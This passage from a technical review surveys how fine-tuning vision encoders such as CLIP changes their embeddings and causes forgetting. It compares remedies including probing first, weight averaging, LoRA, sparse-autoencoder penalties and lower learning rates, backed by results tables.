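On DomainNet, the embeddings of in-domain images moved 30% further than those of shifted images, and fine-tuning also lost the most accuracy on this dataset. FMoW is the exception, with embeddings of satellite images of Africa and Europe moving 15% further than those of North America. Fine-tuning still did worse than linear probing on the African and European images, so it can do harm even when in-domain embeddings don't move further. Distances can't be compared across rows because the encoders differ and some produce longer embeddings.

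Starting fine-tuning from a trained linear probe reduced the movement by a factor of about 9 on FMoW, 17 on Living-17 and 100 on Entity-30. This supports the theory better than the 13% difference does, because the theory attributes the movement to the misaligned head. Part of the reduction may instead come from lower learning rates, since Kumar and colleagues chose the rate separately for each method and note that the best rate tended to be lower when fine-tuning started from a probe.

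### Forgotten concepts and a penalty on movement

In 2023, Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether embedding movement correlates with forgetting. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on nine datasets with six existing methods, then measured each model's zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a refitted linear head on the datasets it wasn't trained on. The table shows the changes in percentage points after full fine-tuning on EuroSAT's satellite photographs, with a head initialized from the class names. The last column shows the changes when their penalty on embedding movement was added to the same training.

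| Tested on | Zero-shot | Refitted head | Refitted head, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | −12.3 | −7.9 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | −18.0 | −5.3 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | −24.6 | −9.8 | +0.5 |
| Textures | −7.1 | −5.9 | +3.2 |
| Traffic signs | −6.4 | −8.4 | +0.9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −7.8 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| RESISC45 (aerial and satellite scenes) | −28.4 | −2.2 | −0.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −14.2 | −5.1 | +2.5 |
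| Average | −14.9 | −5.7 | +0.9 |

On average, zero-shot accuracy fell more than twice as much as accuracy with a refitted head. The difference was greatest on RESISC45, which resembles EuroSAT. Its image embeddings still separated the classes almost as well as before, but they no longer matched the text embeddings of the class names. Zero-shot tests can also exaggerate gains. After fine-tuning on house numbers, zero-shot accuracy on handwritten digits rose by 38 points, while accuracy with a refitted head stayed at 98.6%.

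Accuracy losses that remain after refitting the classifier are evidence of worse image embeddings, and they can be large. Fine-tuning on house numbers lowered refitted accuracy by 24.1 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 18.4 on car models and 18.1 on textures.

Mukhoti and colleagues then tracked how far the embeddings moved during training, using

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \Phi_t(x_i)-\Phi_0(x_i)\rVert^2$$

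where Φ₀(x) and Φ_t(x) are the original and current representations of image x, and N is the number of images. Each representation joins the outputs of several layers, not only the final embedding. Methods that forgot more also moved the representations further, both on the training data and on all the other datasets. Methods with a penalty on weight changes moved them away at first, then partly back, and forgot less.

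This pattern comes from a handful of methods, so some other difference between them could cause both the movement and the forgetting. A stronger test is to restrict the movement and see whether forgetting falls. Mukhoti and colleagues did this by adding λd to the classification loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and d is measured only on the new task's training images. With the penalty, most of the drops in accuracy after EuroSAT training became small gains, as the table shows. Accuracy on EuroSAT itself was 98.5%, compared with 98.8% without the penalty. After training on house numbers, the penalty reduced the drop in CIFAR-100 accuracy from 24.1 points to 5.3.

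The penalty also reduced forgetting in a sequence of two tasks. After CLIP trained on house numbers and then on CIFAR-100, a refitted head scored 97.3% on house numbers with the penalty and 93.2% without it. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 88% either way.

Restricting movement can reduce gains in accuracy when the movement is useful. Ordinary fine-tuning on traffic signs raised refitted accuracy on house numbers by 16.8 points, perhaps because speed-limit signs contain digits. With the penalty, the gain was 8.7 points.

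Mukhoti and colleagues report that preserving only the final layer did little to prevent forgetting. Ypsilantis and colleagues later got good results from a penalty on the final embeddings, but they applied it to varied ImageNet photographs instead of the new task's images. The choice of layers may matter less when the penalty covers a wide range of images.

### Absent classes that separate better after training

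In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found a case where the embeddings improved even though accuracy collapsed on classes left out of fine-tuning. They took a classifier pretrained on many classes, fine-tuned it with its existing head on about half of them in a new style or dataset, and tested it on all the classes in that new setting. For example, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, on sketches of 500 of the 1,000 classes. Its accuracy on sketches of the other 500, the absent classes, fell from about 23% to 3%.

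To test the encoder alone, Mai and colleagues set aside labelled images of every class, including the absent ones, and used them to calculate class averages. When they classified images by the nearest average, fine-tuning raised accuracy on absent classes in all three groups of benchmarks. The full classifier's accuracy on the same classes fell by 15 to 40 points.

The fault therefore had to lie in the head or in its fit with the embeddings. A classifier turns the score s_c of each class into a probability, which one can write as a product of two parts. For an absent class c,

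$$p(c \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{j \in U} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}+\sum_{j \in U} e^{s_j}}}_{\text{any absent class}} \times \underbrace{\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j \in U} e^{s_j}}}_{\text{class } c \text{ among absent classes}}$$

where S is the set of trained classes and U the set of absent ones. Suppose that a sketch of a trumpet scores 6 for "trumpet", 4 for "violin" and 9 for "tiger", and only tigers appeared in the fine-tuning data. Among the absent classes, "trumpet" has a probability of 88%. But the probability that the sketch shows any absent class is only 5%, so the classifier answers "tiger".

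Mai and colleagues found this pattern in their fine-tuned models. When they allowed only absent classes as answers, accuracy on absent classes rose in the first few epochs and then stayed stable, but the total probability the models assigned to those classes kept falling.

The repair is to add one constant γ to the score of every absent class. In the trumpet example, a constant of 4 raises "trumpet" to 10 and makes the answer correct. No further training is necessary, but someone has to choose the constant without images of the absent classes. Mai and colleagues tried two ways:

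- **Score gap:** on the fine-tuning images, calculate how far the scores of the absent classes lie below those of the trained classes that are wrong for the image, and use the average.
- **Mock split:** divide the trained classes into mock "trained" and "absent" groups, and choose the constant that balances accuracy between them.

The table gives percent accuracy on trained and absent classes. The VTAB columns show results for CLIP's ViT-B/32 on eight varied datasets. Office-Home contains 65 classes of household and office objects in four styles.

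| Model | ImageNet-R and sketches, trained | ImageNet-R and sketches, absent | VTAB, trained | VTAB, absent | Office-Home, trained | Office-Home, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 23.5 | 23.8 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 61.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 3.5 | 86.4 | 39.1 | 88.3 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuned, score gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 85.3 | 48.2 | 87.7 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuned, mock split | 60.1 | 54.0 | 47.1 | 67.8 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
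| Trained on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 82.9 |

On ImageNet-R and sketches, both versions of the repair left the model more accurate on absent classes than before fine-tuning. On the other benchmarks, the result depended on how Mai and colleagues chose the constant. With CLIP on VTAB, the score gap recovered only half of the loss, while the mock split overcorrected, and accuracy across all classes was 57.4%, slightly below the 58.3% of the model before fine-tuning. When they chose the constant using the test data, which nobody could do in practice, CLIP reached 69.3%. With the right constant, the fine-tuned encoder was therefore better overall, but a user can't count on finding that constant.

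### Why training on some classes can help others

Mai and colleagues explain the improvement with the same kind of linear encoder that Kumar and colleagues used. After one training step on N images, the embedding z of any other image x becomes

$$z_{\text{new}} = z - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

where η is the learning rate and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of training image x_i. An image moves with the training images it most resembles. If training on sketches of cats teaches the encoder to cope with line drawings, sketches of dogs move in a similar and useful direction. Feature distortion follows from the same formula. Whether the movement helps depends on whether the correction that suits the training images also suits the others.

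The head's ranking of the absent classes survived for a related reason. No training image belonged to an absent class, so nothing pushed the weights of different absent classes in different directions. Mai and colleagues found that these weights changed in nearly the same direction, and that the scores of the correct absent class and the highest-scoring other absent class fell together.

The benefit shrank when the training classes were few or closely related. On sketches, nearest-average accuracy on absent classes rose by 15.6 points after training on 118 random classes, but by 5.5 points after training on 118 breeds and types of dog. On Office-Home, training on five classes with similar embeddings lowered this accuracy by 7.4 points, so the encoder itself got worse in that case.

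The choice of optimiser also mattered. Mai and colleagues combined accuracy on trained and absent classes, over all values of the constant, into one score, which was 0.5 for the Office-Home model before fine-tuning. Plain stochastic gradient descent raised it to between 0.57 and 0.63 at every learning rate and weight decay they tried. Adam and other adaptive optimisers matched this at low learning rates, but at higher ones several scored close to zero, which means that no value of the constant gave good accuracy on both trained and absent classes.

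These findings don't contradict the losses on other kinds of images. The absent classes came from the same style or dataset as the training classes, and the pretrained classifier already knew them. The pretrained model also recognised only 24% of drawings, so it had much to gain from learning about them. Mai and colleagues did not test whether the model still recognised the photographs it was originally trained on. Fifty and colleagues, by contrast, trained CLIP on one mix of images and tested it on birds and aircraft, which it had handled well before. ProtoNet also has no separate head that a constant could correct.

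### Swapping layers of an adversarially trained CLIP

Layer swapping can help locate the damage when fine-tuning makes an encoder worse. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, applied it to versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet images with adversarial perturbations, tiny pixel changes chosen to make a classifier fail. This training makes CLIP much harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images. Averaged over 16 datasets, zero-shot accuracy on unaltered images was 69.8% for the original CLIP and 49.6% to 56.3% for three fine-tuned versions.

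Nie and colleagues replaced the parts of the original CLIP with those of a fine-tuned version, working from input to output and keeping each earlier replacement. On flowers, food and car models, accuracy on unaltered images kept falling as they replaced the middle and deep layers. On ImageNet and four other datasets of everyday objects, it fell mostly during the early replacements and then levelled off.

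They conclude that the deeper layers had overfitted to ImageNet, since those layers combine visual details into meaning. But each deep layer received input from early layers that had already changed, so the experiment can't isolate the deep layers' contribution. The tests were also zero-shot, so some of the loss may come from a worse match with the text encoder.

The changes to the early layers probably don't carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, because training on clean photographs doesn't require them. The first layer had learned to suppress fine detail, where adversarial changes tend to occur. The first attention block, which controls how image patches share information, produced almost the same output for every image. Its outputs for a random photograph and a plain white image had a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

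Overfitting in the deeper layers is more likely to carry over to fine-tuning without adversarial images, because any training on ImageNet could cause it. Nie and colleagues built a defence that leaves every CLIP weight frozen, blurs the input slightly and partly replaces the first attention block's output with a fixed pattern. Its accuracy averaged 67.0% on unaltered images and 57.2% under attack, compared with 52.8% under attack for the best fine-tuned version. Resisting attacks therefore did not require large changes to the deeper layers, which fits the view that those changes did more harm than good. Repeating the layer swaps on a CLIP fine-tuned without adversarial images would show whether the same layers are responsible.

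### Attention maps as a sign of damage

Attention maps show which parts of an image a vision transformer draws on, and they are easier to inspect than embeddings. A large change in these maps after fine-tuning might look like damage to the encoder. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) tested whether attention structure affects accuracy on shifted images.

Ponnock pretrained a small vision transformer without labels on 100 ImageNet classes, then trained classifiers in three ways. Some were trained from random weights, some by fine-tuning all of the pretrained model's weights, and some from random weights with an extra loss that trained them to match the pretrained model's attention. The models trained with this loss ended up with attention 97 times closer to the pretrained model's than the fine-tuned models, even though the fine-tuned models had started from its weights.

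The copies were nevertheless less robust at first. Ponnock divided each model's accuracy on four shifted collections by its accuracy on ordinary images, and this ratio was 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher for the fine-tuned models. Most of that lead arose because a stopping rule based on ordinary accuracy ended the copies' training too early. In one run, the ratio rose by 3.5 points while ordinary accuracy rose by only 1.2. With the full 300 epochs of training, the lead shrank to between 0.1 and 1.1 points, and the copied attention stayed the same. Fine-tuning still led by about 4.5 points on images with artificial noise and blur, though only one fine-tuned model was tested on them.

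Ponnock also changed the attention directly, using a penalty that made different patches attend to different places, with three runs at each of four strengths. The strongest penalty changed how much attention differed between patches by half the gap between the copies and the fine-tuned models, but in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. Robustness at matched accuracy changed by less than one point on average at every strength. With three runs per strength, the uncertainty was between 2.6 and 7.7 points, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

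Large drift in attention is weak evidence that fine-tuning has damaged an encoder, because the fine-tuned models in Ponnock's study had drifted far and were still about as robust as the near-perfect copies, or more so. Ponnock suggests that robustness depends on the features a model learns, but inferred this by ruling out attention, without measuring the features. The study also used a small model pretrained on a narrow set of images, so it can't show what a broadly pretrained encoder such as CLIP loses when its attention changes.

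## Ways to fine-tune with less damage

If a fine-tuned encoder performs worse on unfamiliar images because its weights changed, methods that change the weights less should do less damage. Each method here is therefore also a test of that explanation. To be worth using, a method should beat full fine-tuning on unfamiliar images and a frozen encoder on familiar ones.

### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues proposed first training a linear head on the frozen encoder, then fine-tuning both together. In their theory, the harm comes from starting with a random head that is far from the right one. A head that already fits the data leaves less error to correct, so the updates to the encoder are smaller.

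The proof that probing before fine-tuning protects the encoder covers only the case where the pretrained features are perfect. Probing alone also works perfectly in that case, so the proof shows only that further training need not do harm.

In the paper's experiments, linear probing followed by full fine-tuning averaged 85.7% in-domain accuracy across six training sets, compared with 85.1% for full fine-tuning alone and 82.9% for linear probing alone. Across ten distribution shifts, it averaged 68.9%, compared with 59.3% for full fine-tuning and 66.2% for linear probing. It also changed the embeddings much less than full fine-tuning alone did.

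More than half of the lead that linear probing followed by fine-tuning had over linear probing alone on shifted images came from the two CIFAR-10 shifts, where it scored 5.6 and 10.8 points higher. On Entity-30, Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW, the two methods were within a point of each other, and the main benefit of adding fine-tuning was usually higher in-domain accuracy. On FMoW's satellite images, however, probing first scored 51.8% in-domain, compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features were poor there, so the encoder needed to change more.

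The method did not help in a later test on CLIP. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained on one DomainNet style at a time and tested on the others. Linear probing before fine-tuning averaged 60.0% on the shifted styles, slightly below both full fine-tuning and linear probing alone, and ten points below the original model. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras (iWildCam), the method's F1 was 31.8, better than linear probing alone but worse than full fine-tuning.

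The starting head probably explains the difference. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues started full fine-tuning from CLIP's class-name embeddings, which already suit the encoder, so there was no random head to correct. Probing first replaced those embeddings with a head fitted to a single style, and linear probing on one style had already lowered accuracy on the others. A DINO encoder has no class-name embeddings to start from, and there probing first helped. After training on photographs, it scored 50.3% on the other styles, compared with 38.4% for probing alone.

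### A faster head, or a penalty on distance

Even when the head starts well, long training can still damage the encoder. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a small network that needs one feature its pretraining did not provide. Its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} a_i \max(0,\ w_i^\top x)$$

The vectors w_i act as the encoder and the numbers a_i as the head. At the start, m of the vectors are exactly right, and the last is tiny and points in a random direction. In the main experiment, m was 20, each input had 500 numbers and there were 4,000 training samples.

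A linear probe can't find the right head here, because the missing feature distorts the fit. In the theoretical version of the problem, the features are at right angles and the correct value of every a_i is 1. With unlimited data, a head fitted to only the 20 known features would set each a_i to 1 + 1/(m + π − 1), or about 1.045, to make up for the missing feature. Once the new feature begins to form, the head has to move back towards 1. If the encoder trains at the same rate as the head, the known features shift during this correction.

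In the experiment, probing first gave a low test error early on, and the error was lowest at epoch 160, before the network had learned the new feature. By epoch 5,000 the network had partly learned it, but the known features had deteriorated and the test error had risen. Boursier and Flammarion measured the deterioration by refitting the head on the pretraining task and found it was about as large as after full fine-tuning. Very small changes were enough to cause this deterioration, as the learned vectors still had a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with the correct ones.

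Two alternatives largely prevented the damage. One is two-timescale training, which uses a much higher learning rate for the head:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta_a \nabla_a L, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta_W \nabla_W L, \qquad \eta_a \gg \eta_W$$

W contains the vectors w_i. The learning rates were 0.01 for the head and 0.00001 for W. The head stays close to the best fit for the current encoder, so the encoder is rarely adjusted to compensate for a badly fitted head.

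The new feature can still form because its vector starts very short. If the head refits instantly, a vector's direction changes at a rate proportional to one over its squared length. In the experiment, the new vector was about a thousand times shorter than the others, which would make it turn about a million times faster. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, in the limit where the new vector starts infinitely small, the known features stay fixed and the new vector converges to the missing feature. The number of samples this requires grows with the input dimension but not with the number of known features. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles to each other and that the input dimension is large compared with m².

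The other alternative, called L2-SP, adds a penalty on the distance from the starting weights:

$$L(a, W) + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2$$

Both methods learned the missing feature almost perfectly and left the old ones nearly intact, while linear probing could not reduce the error below a certain level. They needed many more epochs than probing first to reach their best results. The penalty worked well only when it applied to W alone, and penalising changes to the head as well made the results much worse.

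Boursier and Flammarion got similar results when they pretrained a network of 100 neurons for a million steps instead of setting its features by hand. The new task used 10 of the 20 pretrained features and one new one. Two-timescale training and the penalty again did the least damage, but this time probing first did less damage than full fine-tuning.

These results are compatible with the benefits Kumar and colleagues found. They stopped training when in-domain validation accuracy was highest, and probing first also worked well early in the small network's training. Their theory also assumes that the encoder already has all the features it needs. The two papers' findings conflict more directly on the alternatives to probing first. Kumar and colleagues report that, on Living-17, probing first beat both explicit regularisation and a higher learning rate for the head, though they say the question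 needs more extensive study. Nobody has yet settled the question on a large image encoder.

Tests on CLIP provide some evidence that weight penalties help. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested AdamSPD, an optimiser that pulls weights back towards their pretrained values. It scored 67.1% on the shifted DomainNet styles, 5.6 points above full fine-tuning and 4.7 above linear probing, but 3.0 below the original pretrained model. On images from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, it did about as well as full fine-tuning.

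### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, leaves the training itself alone and corrects the result afterwards. It mixes every weight of the fine-tuned model with its original value:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

Here θ₀ is the original weights and θ_ft is the fine-tuned weights. Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. The mixed model is no larger or slower than either of these.

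The table shows results, in per cent, for CLIP's ViT-B/16 after training on ImageNet. Rows marked "first" come from *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), and rows marked "second" come from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026).

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Shifted average |
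|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, first | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT, first | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, second | 81.3 | 70.6 | 65.6 | 45.1 | 36.6 | 54.5 |
| WiSE-FT, second | 82.5 | 73.1 | 75.1 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 61.9 |

In both sets, averaging raised accuracy over full fine-tuning by 1 to 11 points on all four shifted collections, and slightly on ImageNet. In the first set, the averaged model also beat the untouched model everywhere, but in the second it stayed about 2.5 points below the untouched model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' linear probe on the same encoder averaged 56.5% on the four collections and reached 77.0% on ImageNet, so averaging did better than freezing on both measures.

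The two figures for full fine-tuning differ by 4.6 points on average, although the models are equally accurate on ImageNet. The size of a method's improvement therefore depends heavily on which fine-tuned model it starts from or is compared with.

Averaging weights does worse when the original encoder is weak. On iWildCam, Morelli and colleagues report an F1 of 35.6 on unfamiliar cameras for full fine-tuning, 30.8 for an equal mix and 33.1 for the best mix (α = 0.8). The original model scored only 11.0, so mixing its weights back in added little useful knowledge.

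Choosing α on the evaluation benchmarks can also make results look better than a user could expect. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which applied WiSE-FT to a SigLIP 2 model for fashion search, chose α from ten values this way and describes this as standard practice. Tuning one number leaves little room for overfitting, but a user with no images from the unfamiliar domain can't tune α on that domain.

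Model Soups averages several separately fine-tuned models. With five models, it scored 3.5 points higher than full fine-tuning on the shifted DomainNet styles in Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' tests, but 5.1 points lower than CLIP without fine-tuning, and it required five training runs. *MERGETUNE* (2026) continues training after fine-tuning to learn how to merge the original and adapted models. Its motivation is that methods for preventing forgetting during fine-tuning often prevent only part of it.

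### Updating fewer weights

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

With LoRA at rank 8, a 768 by 768 weight matrix W has about 12,000 trainable parameters instead of about 590,000. The encoder can still change, because the update AB can alter every entry of W.

In *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning of Self-supervised ViTs without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues compared LoRA with several alternatives on a DINO encoder pretrained on ImageNet. They also adapted block expansion, a method from language models. Block expansion inserts copies of existing transformer blocks and sets some of their layers to zero, so that the new blocks initially pass their input through unchanged. Training then updates only the new blocks.

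Researchers fine-tuned the encoder on CIFAR-100 and tested whether its embeddings could still classify ImageNet photographs by a vote among the nearest labelled images. This test needs no trained head, so a lower score means worse embeddings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Trainable weights | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.08 million | 80.6 | 76.1 |
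| Full fine-tuning | 85.9 million | 88.1 | 25.2 |
| Top three blocks only | 21.3 million | 84.6 | 74.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.4 million | 88.3 | 66.0 |
| Block expansion, three new blocks | 21.3 million | 88.6 | 74.6 |

Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 lost two thirds of the encoder's ImageNet accuracy. LoRA and block expansion matched full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, beating the frozen encoder by about eight points, and kept far more of the ImageNet accuracy. The number of trainable weights doesn't predict the damage. LoRA trained about a fiftieth as many weights as block expansion but lost ten points on ImageNet, while block expansion lost 1.5. LoRA's corrections reached every layer, including the early ones, while block expansion left all the original weights unchanged. LoRA forgot more when trained on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with only ten classes, than on CIFAR-100.

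In *Quantified Task Misalignment to Inform PEFT* (2024), Niss, Vogt-Lowell and Tsiligkaridis tested another way to choose which weights to train. Their method, A-CLIP, trains only the input projections of CLIP's attention layers, which prepare each image patch or word for comparison with the others. They compared it with full fine-tuning, LoRA, a small adapter, and BitFit, which trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output. They fine-tuned CLIP on car models, traffic signs or house numbers and tested it on five unrelated datasets.

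A-CLIP, BitFit and full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on the new task. A-CLIP generally kept CLIP's accuracy on the unrelated datasets, while full fine-tuning lost some of it after training on traffic signs and house numbers. BitFit forgot the most, although it trains very few weights. LoRA forgot the least but also learned the least. Niss and colleagues took several training settings from earlier work and note that LoRA trained poorly on many of the tasks, so it may have forgotten less partly because it trained too little. Their tests compare images with class names, so some of the forgetting may be misalignment with the text encoder.

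Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' tests offer the broadest comparison of these methods on one encoder, CLIP's ViT-B/16. One of their baselines trains a fixed random tenth of the weights. In GMixout, the trained tenth changes during training. Each random tenth trains for 100 steps or so, while the other weights stay at a set of anchor values Φ. The anchor then moves halfway towards the newly trained weights Δ:

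$$\Phi_i = 0.5\,\Phi_{i-1} + 0.5\,\Delta_i$$

The table gives accuracy in per cent on shifted DomainNet styles and on ImageNet and its four shifted collections, and F1 on iWildCam.

| Method | DomainNet, shifted | iWildCam, in-domain | iWildCam, shifted | ImageNet | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70.1 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| Linear probing | 62.4 | 31.6 | 24.7 | 77.0 | 56.5 |
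| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 46.5 | 36.4 | 83.7 | 56.5 |
| Model Soups | 65.0 | 46.8 | 37.6 | 84.4 | 60.0 |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 49.7 | 35.9 | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| Fixed random tenth | 69.4 | 47.9 | 35.2 | 83.2 | 60.5 |
| GMixout | 72.6 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 82.8 | 60.7 |

LoRA and the random tenth beat linear probing in every column. They also beat full fine-tuning by about eight points on the shifted DomainNet styles, with almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy. Both were slightly worse than full fine-tuning on the unfamiliar wildlife cameras, where CLIP needed to learn a lot.

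GMixout was the only method in the table to beat the untouched model on DomainNet. Updating only a tenth of the weights seems essential to this. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained on sketches with the same moving anchor but updated all the weights, accuracy on the other styles fell from 75.3% to 68.3%.

Partial updates can still cause severe forgetting. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LoRA training on 160 satellite photographs lowered CLIP's accuracy on other datasets by 14 points. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), a vision-language model trained with LoRA on one medical dataset lost over 50% of its performance on that dataset after LoRA training on another. This loss was measured on the whole model, including the part that generates the answers, so it is weak evidence about forgetting in the image encoder.

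### Penalising new features

Mukhoti and colleagues' method penalizes changes in the embeddings rather than in the weights. Morelli and colleagues tried to make such a penalty more selective, so that fine-tuning could change how strongly CLIP represents each concept but not introduce new ones.

To find the concepts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It computes a long list of numbers s from the embedding r, sets all but the k largest to zero, and reconstructs the embedding as W_d s. The columns of W_d are the dictionary entries. Each is a direction in the embedding space, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as ladders or red paint.

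They trained the autoencoder on the original CLIP's embeddings and froze it. During fine-tuning, they added two penalties to the classification loss:

$$\lambda_{\text{resid}}\lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{p}\sum_{k \notin A}|s_k^{\text{ft}}|$$

Δr is the change in an image's embedding since fine-tuning began, Δs is the change in its list of features, and p is the length of that list. The first penalty discourages changes that the dictionary can't describe. The second adds up the strengths after fine-tuning, s_k^ft, of all features outside A, the set that was active for the image in the original model, so it penalizes only newly active features. The method, SAE-FT, doesn't need the autoencoder after training.

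In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the schooner feature was still active but weaker, and the pirate ship feature had become the strongest.

The table shows how much SAE-FT and a plain penalty on ‖Δr‖² each changed the embeddings. Similarity is centred kernel alignment, which compares how two encoders arrange the same images and ignores rotation and overall scale. A value of 1 means the arrangements match. Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in the embeddings that the original dictionary can't reconstruct. It exceeds 1 when the reconstruction is less accurate than using the mean embedding for every image. Feature overlap is the share of the original model's features that remain active.

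| Model | Similarity to original | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap | ImageNet | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Plain penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9 | 64.6 |

The three methods that kept the embeddings closer to the original beat full fine-tuning by more than five points on the shifted images and did no worse on ImageNet. This supports the idea that moving the embeddings far from the original causes the damage. But distance and accuracy are only loosely related, since WiSE-FT moved the embeddings much further than the plain penalty and was almost as accurate. Morelli and colleagues also took the accuracies for full fine-tuning and WiSE-FT from earlier papers, so small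 differences between rows mean little.

SAE-FT scored only 0.1 points higher than the plain penalty on shifted images, a difference equal to its variation between runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal. The advantage was larger on iWildCam, where the original model is weak. SAE-FT's F1 on unfamiliar cameras was 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty and 35.6 for full fine-tuning, though its results varied by 1.6 points between runs.

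Full fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on four other datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech101 and STL) from 86.7% to 83.1%, while SAE-FT raised it to 87.8%. All four contain everyday objects, as ImageNet does, so the test can't show whether SAE-FT protects CLIP's knowledge of more distant subjects such as satellite photographs.

### A lower learning rate

The simplest way to keep the weights close to their pretrained values is to use a lower learning rate. A 2025 survey, *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains*, lists PADCLIP, a method for CLIP that prevents forgetting mainly through low and carefully controlled learning rates.

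A study at the ICLR 2026 conference goes further and argues that forgetting is largely avoidable with ordinary training settings. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning VLMs without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with three billion weights. They trained it for about 80,000 steps on multiple-choice questions that ask for the class of an ImageNet photograph. They then tested it in a two-by-two design that separates changes in the images from changes in the questions:

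| | Familiar kind of image | Unfamiliar kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| **Same question** | ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | flowers, car models, Caltech101 |
| **New questions** | ImageWikiQA, which asks for facts about the object in an ImageNet photograph | MMMU and VMCBench, two broad tests of visual reasoning |

Li and colleagues trained one part of the model at a time, either the language model, the image encoder, or the projector (a small component that connects them). The next table shows accuracy on the training task, which was 80.1% before fine-tuning, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the two kinds of new question.

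| Part trained | Learning rate | Training task | New questions, familiar images | New questions, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.00001 | 91.6 | −16.6 | −33.6 |
| Language model | 0.000001 | 91.4 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Language model, LoRA | 0.0001 | 91.1 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Image encoder | 0.00001 | 91.1 | −9.9 | −2.8 |
| Image encoder | 0.000001 | 91.0 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Projector | 0.00001 | 89.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

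Cutting the learning rate tenfold removed nearly all of the loss on unfamiliar images and lowered the score on the training task by at most 0.2 points. LoRA did almost as well. Training only the projector, with the encoder and language model frozen, also protected performance on unfamiliar images, but the model learned less. The low rate also worked with larger and older models, and with training on microscope images of blood cells and on surgical video. However, one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, still lost 3.7 points on new questions about unfamiliar images.

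New questions about familiar images were the main exception. Li and colleagues report that accuracy on ImageWikiQA fell from 53.4% to 43.0% when they trained the language model at the low rate. Their table lists a gain of 1.1 points for the same setting, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Their follow-up experiment starts from the lower accuracy, so the loss is probably real, but the figures in that column deserve caution.

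The follow-up suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped following the question, though it may well have kept its knowledge of the object. Li and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each question with the name of the object's class. The original model's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 42.1%, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 43.0% to 5.6% because it kept choosing the class name. Replacing half of the training data with varied questions about other images restored accuracy on ImageWikiQA and kept accuracy on the training task within about a point.

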